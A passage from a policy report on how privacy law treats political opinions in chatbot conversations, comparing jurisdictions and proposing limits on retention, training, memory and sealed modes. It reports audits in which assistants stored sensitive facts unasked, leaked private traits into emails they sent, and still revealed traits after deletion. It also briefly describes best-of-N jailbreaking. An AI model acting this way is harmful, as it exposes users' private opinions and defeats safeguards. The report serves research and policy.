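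Japan excludes more, because its regulator's guidelines leave out information that only allows someone to guess at a sensitive fact, such as the purchase or loan of a book about religion. Chats about lentils and insulation would presumably be excluded too. Brazil's law applies the rules on sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and may harm the person, so a wrong or embarrassing guess about someone's political party could be covered.

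South Korea has gone furthest in practice. In November 2024 its regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won (roughly $15 million) over its handling of sensitive data from some 980,000 Facebook users. Meta had collected religious and political views from their profiles without separate consent, and had analysed the pages they liked and the adverts they clicked to build advertising topics on matters such as religion and sexuality. Users had entered the political views themselves, so the decision does not settle whether a party preference guessed from chats would be treated the same way.

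### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty, is not yet in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026), from a June committee meeting, lists 34. Until it takes effect, the 1981 text applies, and that text also requires safeguards for data revealing political opinions.

The committee responsible for the treaty is writing guidelines on how it applies to language models and agents. The May 2026 version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), lists political opinions among the data that such systems may process or infer, including through "conversational disclosures". The guidelines also state that harmless-looking data can act as proxies, and that combining them may amount to processing sensitive data "even where such information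 was not intentionally collected".

This is broader than the ICO's test and fits poorly with the treaty. Article 6 of Convention 108+ covers data processed "for the information they reveal", which suggests purpose matters. The treaty's official explanation gives the example of security cameras in a shopping area. Their footage shows people's skin colour, but it does not generally count as sensitive if the operator uses it only for security. A provider could argue that its stored chats are like that footage. The drafters would probably answer that a chatbot, unlike a camera, analyses everything it receives.

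The drafters' proposed safeguards include strict limits on the purposes of processing, less processing of sensitive data, and restrictions on profiling people by inference. They also want extra care with agents, which could combine a chat with the user's mailbox or calendar without being asked. If Jana let an agent search her email for a plumber's invoice, it might come across a political party's newsletter. The drafters add that an impact assessment does not make processing lawful, and that a company may have to abandon a feature if it cannot reduce the risks enough.

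A revised draft of 26 August went further on memory. It would have companies switch persistent memory off by default unless continuity serves a specified purpose and they have addressed the risks, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). Companies would also have to be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of memory, not just in the visible chat history. The draft adds that a system can process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the user's message or the reply. This applies to a chatbot that adapts to someone's political opinions without mentioning them.

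The guidelines would explain the treaty without adding obligations to it, so nobody could fine a provider for breaching them alone. National regulators and courts could still use them to interpret the law. The Council of Europe asked governments for comments in November 2025 and again in June 2026. The August text is still a draft. PPC Land says the committee will probably adopt the guidelines at its November 2026 meeting, although the agenda did not commit to a date.

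### What American law leaves open

California's list of sensitive information includes racial or ethnic origin, immigration status, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health and sexual orientation. It is the only state list that includes philosophical beliefs. A committed environmentalist might argue that her views are a philosophy, but it would be hard to say the same of a bare statement of how someone votes. Virginia's list, which most other states have followed with small changes, includes religious beliefs but not philosophical ones. Several states have added gender identity or neural data, but not political opinions.

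One likely reason is that party affiliation is less private in the United States. Voters in about thirty states can register with a party, and campaigns can usually obtain the lists. The state privacy laws also apply mainly to businesses, so they typically don't cover candidates' campaigns. The UK applies its privacy law to parties but gives them a conditional exception.

California's list of sensitive data includes the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages unless the business is the intended recipient. A chatbot provider is presumably the intended recipient of what Jana types into the chatbot, but not of an email from her brother that the chatbot reads through a connected account. A sentence about his party could therefore be sensitive in the email but not when Jana types it into the chat.

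California law counts inferences about a person as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of that person's preferences, attitudes or behaviour, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people may ask to see them. A company doesn't need a Californian's consent to create a label such as "probably votes Green", but she could ask to see it and ask the company to correct it if it was wrong. She could not insist on its deletion, because the right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from her.

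The Californian law also helps explain the promise in OpenAI's US privacy policy not to infer characteristics from sensitive data. People can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business aims to infer characteristics about them from it. OpenAI's wording closely follows this exemption for businesses that don't. If the policy uses "sensitive data" in the Californian sense, the promise does not cover political opinions.

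The United States has no general federal privacy law to fill the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has occasionally applied its fairness power to political data. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics derived from people's phone locations, including their political activities. The case shows that an American company can face FTC action for inferring people's politics, but it depended on the FTC's judgement about one company's conduct. A chatbot provider that disclosed its inferences and kept its promises would be much harder to challenge.

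### Who restrains the state

American law protects political opinions somewhat more when the federal government holds the record. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as free speech and assembly, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. The Act may therefore restrict an agency from recording that someone attended a Green rally, but that restriction does not apply to a company that learns the same thing from a chatbot conversation.

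Data protection laws in the UK, Brazil and South Korea apply to public bodies as well as companies, with exemptions for matters such as national security. British police may process data revealing political opinions without consent only where strictly necessary. Japan's consent rule applies to businesses, and a separate chapter of its law covers public bodies. India's government can exempt its agencies entirely from the country's 2023 data protection act for reasons that include security and public order.

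China's privacy law nominally covers state bodies too, but they do not need consent to process personal data for their legal duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to keep records and report to the authorities when they discover users engaging in illegal activities. Where the law criminalises opposition, providers may therefore have to report the political messages that most need protection.

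### One product under several laws

A provider with one chatbot for the whole world could apply the strictest rule everywhere. This would roughly mean asking for separate consent, as in South Korea, and treating inferred political opinions as sensitive, as the GDPR does on a broad reading. Users in Texas would then get protection that their legislators never required, and the company would lose training data and some personalisation that its competitors kept. Even then, users would not all have the same protection, because company policy cannot override a legal duty to report them.

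The alternative is to vary the product by country, as companies already do. When Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to select adverts, it initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, whose laws all name political opinions. Brazil's law does too, but Meta did not leave Brazil out, so companies evidently consider more than a law's wording. They may also weigh how likely a regulator is to act and how large the fine could be.

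If the rules vary by country, companies also have to decide whose country counts. They usually go by the user's account or location, which works when Jana mentions her own vote. But if her cousin in Texas typed that Jana's brother had joined the banned party, the provider would probably store the message under its American settings, even though the brother is the one at risk and lives in the EU.

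## Which limits should developers adopt?

Developers should delete ordinary chats soon after their users do, train only on chats from people who have agreed to it, and store no political label unless the user asks for one. They should also offer a mode in which they cannot read the conversation. These limits draw on four approaches to protecting political opinions, each of which works better for some uses of a chat than for others.

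### Four approaches

One approach is to protect every conversation as if it were sensitive. This avoids having to judge which chats are political and creating a list of users who discuss politics. It also protects people whose opinions become dangerous to hold only after a change of government. A contribution on the OECD's AI policy site takes this approach, proposing strong encryption and automatic deletion of chat histories, for example after three months. It also wants policymakers to explore giving chats a legal privilege like the one that protects what people tell their lawyers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called for such an "AI privilege", according to *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that privileges are narrow exceptions to the rule that courts may see relevant evidence. A privilege also wouldn't stop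 developers from training on chats or storing them in a chatbot's memory, and it wouldn't prevent leaks.

A company could instead identify political content and apply stricter rules only to that. Fewer than 4% of the conversations in Zu's collections touched on politics, so the rest would remain available for training and personalisation. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce supports a version of this for training data. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of chatbot memory, proposes something similar for stored facts. Ordinary facts would remain easy to reach, while riskier ones would need consent or a PIN, or have restricted access.

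A third group would leave the decision to the user. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, argue that privacy judgements depend heavily on context, so people need help protecting themselves while they are chatting. A user might want the assistant to know how she votes when she compares coalitions, but not when she asks for help with a job application, and no company can predict that for her. Providers also favour user choice, though mostly in a weaker form, a setting that stays on unless the user turns it off.

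The remaining approach is to restrict harmful uses of chats and mostly leave collection alone. Stored chats do no harm until someone uses them, and the same sentence can get Jana a better answer or lose her a job. A forbidden use, such as choosing adverts by party, is also easier to define than political data. EU lawmakers took this approach when they banned platforms from targeting adverts with sensitive profiles, and so did Meta when it promised not to use political conversations for adverts. But a company's promise does not stop a hacker or a foreign court from obtaining the chats.

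### How long to keep chats

If a provider receives the same number of chats every day, the number it holds is that daily number multiplied by the number of days it keeps them. Keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days therefore means holding about 61 times as many. The table shows the result for a service that receives a million chats a day, using the shares in Zu's collections.

| Storage period | Chats held | Political chats | Chats with the user's own political opinion |
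|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 1.2 million | 136,000 |
| Three months | 91 million | 3.5 million | 412,000 |
| Five years | 1.83 billion | 71 million | 8.3 million |

The difference at a real company would be smaller. Anthropic keeps five-year copies only of chats from users who allow training, and the 30-day period starts only when a user deletes a chat, which many users never do.

The more conversations a provider stores, the more people are exposed when somebody gets access to them. Christakis warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, which name no suspect and demand the identity of anyone who entered a given prompt. If police sought everyone who had asked about a banned party, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could identify users from the past month, while one that keeps them for five years could identify users from that whole period.

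Safety teams do need some chat history, because a check on any single message could miss some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends a model hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as one reason for a rule that began in June 2026. The rule required business customers whose chats Anthropic had not previously stored to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. Another reason was to detect espionage and extortion campaigns, which become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company later exempted eligible customers for two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, until a new monitoring system is ready.

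If 30 days is enough to monitor the models that Anthropic considers most open to misuse, safety probably doesn't require keeping everyone's chats for years. Keeping chats longer might help catch slower campaigns, such as an influence operation that builds up before an election, but a provider could handle these by keeping only suspicious accounts' chats for longer.

Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years. This is reasonable for a real extortion campaign, but not for Jana's worried message about her brother. Providers should therefore confirm or clear each flag within the ordinary 30 days and delete the chats they clear. Providers could also copy Anthropic's access rules for its business customers' stored chats. By default, no employee can read those chats. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a flagged chat, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

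Providers need to keep even less for legal claims. If a user sues over advice from a chatbot, the provider needs that user's chats, and it can stop deleting them when it learns of the dispute. The GDPR's exception for legal claims would hardly cover keeping everyone's chats in case somebody sues. A court can still order a company to stop deleting chats, as happened to OpenAI. Christakis reports that the publishers first demanded 20 million conversations and later demanded another 108 million. But such an order can preserve only chats that still exist, so a provider that deletes promptly starts with a month of old chats instead of years of them.

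Storage limits work best when they cover every conversation. If a provider deleted only political chats early, it would have to search all its stored chats to find them, and it would still keep everyday chats that hint at someone's politics. Leaving deletion to users protects only those who remember to do it. Automatic deletion after three months, with a button for saving a chat, would make deletion the default and still let users keep the chats they want.

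Outsiders can only partly check whether a provider follows a storage limit. A researcher could open accounts, write chats containing invented phrases, delete the chats and request a copy of her data after 31 days. If the phrases appeared, the provider would have broken its rule. If they did not appear, they might still exist in records that users cannot download. A regulator could settle the question by making the provider search all its storage for the phrases while an inspector watched.

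### Whether to train on political chats

Suppose a provider wants to train on a million chats, 3.9% of them political, as in Zu's collections. It runs a filter that catches 95% of the political chats and wrongly removes 5% of the others.

| | Political chats | Other chats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 37,050 | 48,050 | 85,100 |
| Kept for training | 1,950 | 912,950 | 914,900 |
| All | 39,000 | 961,000 | 1,000,000 |

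The filter reduces the political share of the training set from 3.9% to about 0.2%, but more than half of what it removes is not political. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would keep about 38,000 more non-political chats, while raising recall to 99% would remove only another 1,560 political ones. Developers should work on false positives if they are worried about losing data, and on recall if they are worried about the people whose political chats the filter misses.

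Filtering out only chats that contain the user's own opinion would not solve the problem. About 4,500 of the million chats would qualify. With the same error rates, the filter would catch about 4,300 of them and wrongly remove almost 50,000 others. The narrower target would save data only if the filter were much better at recognising ordinary chats.

A real filter might wrongly remove fewer chats but miss more political ones. In Zu's study, 23% of the messages that GPT-4.1-mini labelled political were not political, compared with 56% of the chats removed in this example. But human coders found politics in 1.1% of the messages that Zu's first screen had discarded. If a provider's filter missed chats at a similar rate, about 10,000 political chats per million would remain, five times as many as in the table.

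The filter must also process political opinions to remove them, so on a strict reading of the GDPR this processing needs its own Article 9 exception. If the provider saved the filter's decisions with the users' accounts, it would have a list of 85,100 chats by supposedly political people, and most entries would be wrong. The provider should therefore remove the account links first, run the filter on the copies, delete what the filter catches and record only the totals.

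Asking users before training on their chats avoids much of this, because the provider can leave most people's chats out of training without knowing which are political. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, suggest how a company might improve a chatbot without reading its users' chats. It could train on public or licensed text, text written by other models, and conversations that users choose to report. It might also use federated learning, in which each user's device calculates an update to the model and the company sees only the combined result. They accept that some improvements would be slower and less precise.

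Opt-in consent is not enough on its own, because a user can agree to the use of her own political opinions but not her brother's. People who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so a model trained only on chats from the first group might serve the second less well. The best arrangement is probably to ask for consent, filter the chats of those who agree, and delete the training copies when training ends. Restricting uses matters less here, because the training set is a greater risk than the finished model.

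An auditor could test the filter with invented chats that state a view, imply one or describe a relative's party, and publish the share caught for each type and language. The auditor should also break the results down by party, because a filter that recognised Green voters more often than Christian Democrats would leave the training data politically lopsided. Checking whether a provider respects the training switch is harder. Researchers can type invented details into accounts with training switched off and later try to get a new model to produce them. If the model does, that is evidence that the provider trained on those chats. A failed attempt proves little, because models rarely memorise something they have seen only a few times.

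### What the chatbot may infer and remember

A provider could limit political inference with five rules. It could store no political labels for users, forbid the chatbot from guessing a user's politics unprompted, use political remarks only in the conversation where the user made them, show users what it has inferred about them, and, when a user deletes a chat, delete everything derived from it.

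Storing no political labels is the easiest limit to defend, because the provider would normally need explicit consent to keep a note such as "probably votes Green". Current practice falls far short of asking for consent, at least for sensitive data in general. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users who had requested their data under the GDPR. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request such as "remember that". GPT-4o classed 7% of the entries as special category data, most often about health, and 54% of the users had at least one such entry. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators in only 74% of cases on average.

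In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika using two invented people, each with 83 personal traits. ChatGPT did not save these people's political orientation when they mentioned it in ordinary conversation, but it did when the same kind of information appeared in pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive information unasked may therefore work when users state their politics plainly but fail when they paste in an email or a party newsletter. Two invented people are too few to be sure, and the older ChatGPT model that Karadal and Kekülluoglu tested did save a plainly stated political view unasked.

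Developers can enforce a rule against storing political labels without a separate filter, because the model already reads each message to answer it. They can train the model not to save political facts about the user to memory, and to follow an instruction to "remember" something only when it comes from the user rather than from pasted text. Anyone can test this by mentioning a vote in one chat, pasting a newsletter into another, and then checking the memory.

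A ban on unprompted guesses is harder to define. A chatbot clearly breaks it by telling Jana she sounds like a Green voter, or by slanting a factual answer because she cooks lentils. But every word in a conversation changes the likely reply a little, so no developer can promise that her lentils will have no effect. A workable rule would require that answers to a published list of factual questions not vary with hints about the user's politics. Researchers could test this with pairs of accounts that differ only in their everyday chats, repeating each question many times to separate a real difference from random variation. Timoneda's scripted conversations show that outsiders can run this kind of test at scale, although the scripted users stated their opinions outright.

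Limiting a political remark to one conversation would let Jana get a useful answer about coalitions without the remark affecting next month's answers. The main drawback is that she would have to repeat herself. Jarin and colleagues show why the limit matters once a chatbot can act for its user. They had Gemini write and send emails, and checked whether these contained personal details that appeared only in its memory. About 32% of the attempts leaked the detail in question, and 59 of the 83 traits leaked at least once. The leaked traits included an immigration status and the story of someone whose family had rejected him for being gay. A political opinion in an email to a landlord would be a comparable failure. A researcher can test the limit by telling the assistant something in one chat, then starting another and asking for an answer or an email that could reveal it.

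Showing users every inference seems like an improvement, and the audit suggests that memory pages are far from complete. Asking each assistant directly about each trait revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the traits than its memory page did. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the traits on their memory pages after ordinary conversations. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make providers disclose everything about a user that can influence later answers.

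However, a page that lists a person's politics is risky, because a partner or a border guard who opened Jana's phone could read it. If the provider has no political label for her, it should not create one just to show it. The duty should cover what the provider stores or uses, and users should have to enter a password to see the sensitive parts.

Deletion currently removes less information than people might expect. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often, on average across their tests, the answers still revealed the trait.

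| Assistant | Answers that still revealed the trait |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, especially for traits with few possible values, such as relationship status, though the researchers gave their invented people unusual details to reduce this problem. The two-day wait is also much shorter than the 30 days OpenAI allows itself to clear its systems. But a company that briefly keeps deleted data for security has no reason to let the chatbot use them, so the deleted facts should disappear from its answers at once. Repeating the test after 31 days would show whether the remaining correct answers are due only to delayed deletion.

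A proper deletion rule would cover notes, summaries and training copies as well as the chat. It could not cover models the provider has already trained, which is another reason to ask users before training on their chats.

User choice is more useful for memory than for the other stages, because people can judge a specific note such as "votes Green" better than a general policy. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message, warns the user and suggests a different wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided the sensitive attribution while keeping roughly the same meaning. The open models they used have at least 20 billion parameters, so many people would need a better computer to run the tool without sending the original message to another company.

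Warnings are not enough on their own, though. Wang and colleagues found that people are poor judges of what a model can infer, and the users Tran and colleagues surveyed kept confiding in ChatGPT even though they doubted that their chats would stay private.

### Designs that prevent the provider from reading

All the limits so far depend on the provider keeping its word. In March 2026, Christakis proposed a stricter alternative called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of the chatbot where both the system's design and the provider's policies limit the provider's access to conversations. The provider would not train on these conversations, show adverts alongside them or use them to select adverts elsewhere. It would store them only briefly, and staff could read them only in exceptional cases that leave an audit trail. Any memory would stay inside the sealed part, where the user could see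 and delete it. Encryption and separate storage would make these promises harder to break.

Temporary chats offer less protection, because the provider can still read them. ChatGPT's locked chats, introduced in October 2026, offer even less. They hide selected chats behind a PIN, which would help if Jana shared a tablet with her brother. But according to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, they do not add end-to-end encryption, shorten storage or change the training setting. They also do not erase what ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, also points out that locking does not change how OpenAI stores and uses the chats.

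A sealed mode for political opinions should accept any subject, unlike the Sealed Mode that Christakis developed for health. He suggests restricting the sealed part to one topic and refusing other requests, to stop people from using it for everything, including abuse. But political opinions also come up in conversations about other subjects. Jana's message about her brother is about her family and possibly about criminal law, and she would probably not think to open a section called "Politics" first. If she did, the provider would also learn something about her from that choice.

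Meta announced a mode of this kind for WhatsApp and its AI app on 13 May 2026, under the name Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire call it the first real-world deployment of the Sealed Mode idea. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. A message passes through it as follows:

1. The user's phone asks the server's hardware for cryptographic proof of which software is running. If the software does not match the version that Meta has published, the phone sends nothing.
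2. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that it shares only with the isolated part of the server.
3. Another company, Fastly, passes the message on. Fastly can see who is sending but not what, and Meta can see that an encrypted message has arrived but not from whom.
4. Inside the isolated part, the software decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the software encrypts the reply and erases both from its memory.

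Two security firms have examined the technology. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed all the serious ones before release. NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier feature that summarises messages and confirmed that the feature kept no data afterwards. The firm also warned that the anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not cooperating to identify users. Researchers have broken into similar hardware before, so the design makes reading chats much harder but not impossible.

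The mode is less convenient for users because it handles only text and the chatbot forgets everything when the chat ends. Meta also loses training data and most of its knowledge of how people use the product.

Confer, a chatbot by the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, encrypts prompts and replies so that companies and advertisers cannot read them, according to Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem*. People who do not want to run a whole model at home can still benefit from keeping only the chatbot's memory there, as Jarin and colleagues suggest for highly sensitive facts. Jana's phone could store "votes Green" and, with her permission, add it to a question about coalitions, so the provider would see it only when it was relevant.

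Anthropic has announced some of this separation for large organisations, with a phased launch planned from autumn 2026. Its new monitoring system will let a business keep its logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will scan recent traffic for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic employees will not need to read the chats. This would not suit private users, because a person planning an attack would receive the warnings about his own chats. It would also not help an employee who discusses politics on a company account, because her employer would hold the logs.

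### Objections

The most serious objection is that a provider that cannot read chats cannot notice people planning violence. OpenAI faced criticism for not referring a user to the police before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. If it had been unable to read the user's chats, it would have had nothing to refer. Meta's design can still refuse dangerous requests and temporarily block people who keep making them, because the safety software runs inside the isolated part of the server. But Christakis and Swire accept that this software will miss some ambiguous requests, role-play that hides a real intention, and harmful requests that build up over many messages. Ordinary chatbots also miss some of these, but their providers can have a person review the account.

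Some dangerous people would choose the sealed mode for this reason, and developers have to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving everyone else's chats readable. Christakis and Swire add that investigators still have phones, location records, contacts and cloud backups.

Much abuse detection also does not require reading old conversations. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 14,825 reports of child sexual exploitation. About 85% came from comparing uploaded files with known abuse images, which a company can do on upload. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking or similar conduct, although these may include some of the most urgent cases. A 30-day limit on ordinary chats would not affect the file checks.

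Bias testing is a weaker reason for keeping political data. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot treats Green and conservative voters differently can test it with invented users, as Timoneda did. Jarin and colleagues have shown that the same method works on ordinary accounts with memory, although collecting the data from five assistants took about 400 hours of automated conversation. Invented users may miss problems that affect real people, such as worse answers to someone who writes in dialect. A paid panel of volunteers who state their politics for the test could find such problems, and the developer could delete their data afterwards.

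These limits would deprive researchers of some material, since much of what the public knows about political chats comes from logs. But most of those logs came from people who had agreed to publication or donated their own histories, and neither route requires the provider to keep extra copies. Shorter storage would shrink the archives that people can donate, so providers should let users download their chats before automatic deletion. Donors are not typical users, but that is a smaller problem than companies storing everyone's conversations.

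Users who want a chatbot to remember their politics should have that option. A user could write "I vote Green" in her custom instructions, or say yes when the chatbot offers to remember it. She would then be consenting to a specific use of a specific statement. The provider could ask again after a year and delete the note if she did not reply. If a user never asks for this, the chatbot should forget her politics by default, without making her search the settings.

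### The limits compared

The evidence column rates how well research supports the need for a limit or shows that it works.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | Already required in the EU? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete ordinary chats and their copies within 30 days of the user deleting them | Years of old chats reaching hackers, courts or police | Less training data; slow misuse campaigns are harder to spot | Partly: companies may keep data only as long as necessary, but no law sets a number of days | Strong: courts have obtained stored chats, and leaks have exposed others |
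| Confirm or clear safety flags within 30 days | Long storage of worried or innocent messages | More reviewers, who read more private chats | Partly, for the same reason | Weak: providers publish little about their errors |
| Train only on chats from users who opt in | Reuse of private opinions without agreement | Less data, from less typical users | On a strict reading, yes for political chats; the GDPR omnibus may change this | Strong that training is the default; weak that models repeat private chats |
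| Filter political opinions from training | Most stated opinions entering the training set | About 48,000 harmless chats per million in the example above | Not expressly, though the EDPB's taskforce wants sensitive data deleted before training | Moderate: Zu's labelling shows that filters work but make many errors |
| Store no political label unless the user asks | A short, searchable record of someone's politics | Users have to repeat themselves | In effect, yes: the label normally needs explicit consent | Strong for sensitive data in general; limited for politics |
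| Make no unprompted political guesses | Wrong labels and slanted facts | Some answers fit the user less well | Partly: the GDPR covers a recorded guess more clearly than a shift in answers | Moderate: mostly scripted users |
| Use political remarks only in the conversation where they occur | Opinions appearing in unrelated answers or emails | Less continuity | Not expressly | Moderate: one test of emails, on Gemini only |
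| Show users all stored inferences | Hidden profiles | A page that others could read on the user's phone | Largely: people can request a copy of their data | Moderate: one audit with two invented people |
| Make deletion reach notes, summaries and training copies | Deleted opinions that still shape answers | Engineering work; it cannot reach trained models | Largely: people have a right to erasure, with exceptions | Moderate: the same audit, after only 48 hours |
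| Choose no adverts by political profile | Political targeting and exclusion | Advertising income | Yes for online platforms; unclear for private chatbots | Moderate: researchers found such labels on X, but not in a chatbot |
| Offer a sealed mode for any subject | Reading by staff, courts, police and most hackers | No memory in Meta's version; weaker detection of abuse | No | Moderate: outside audits support the design, but researchers have broken similar hardware |
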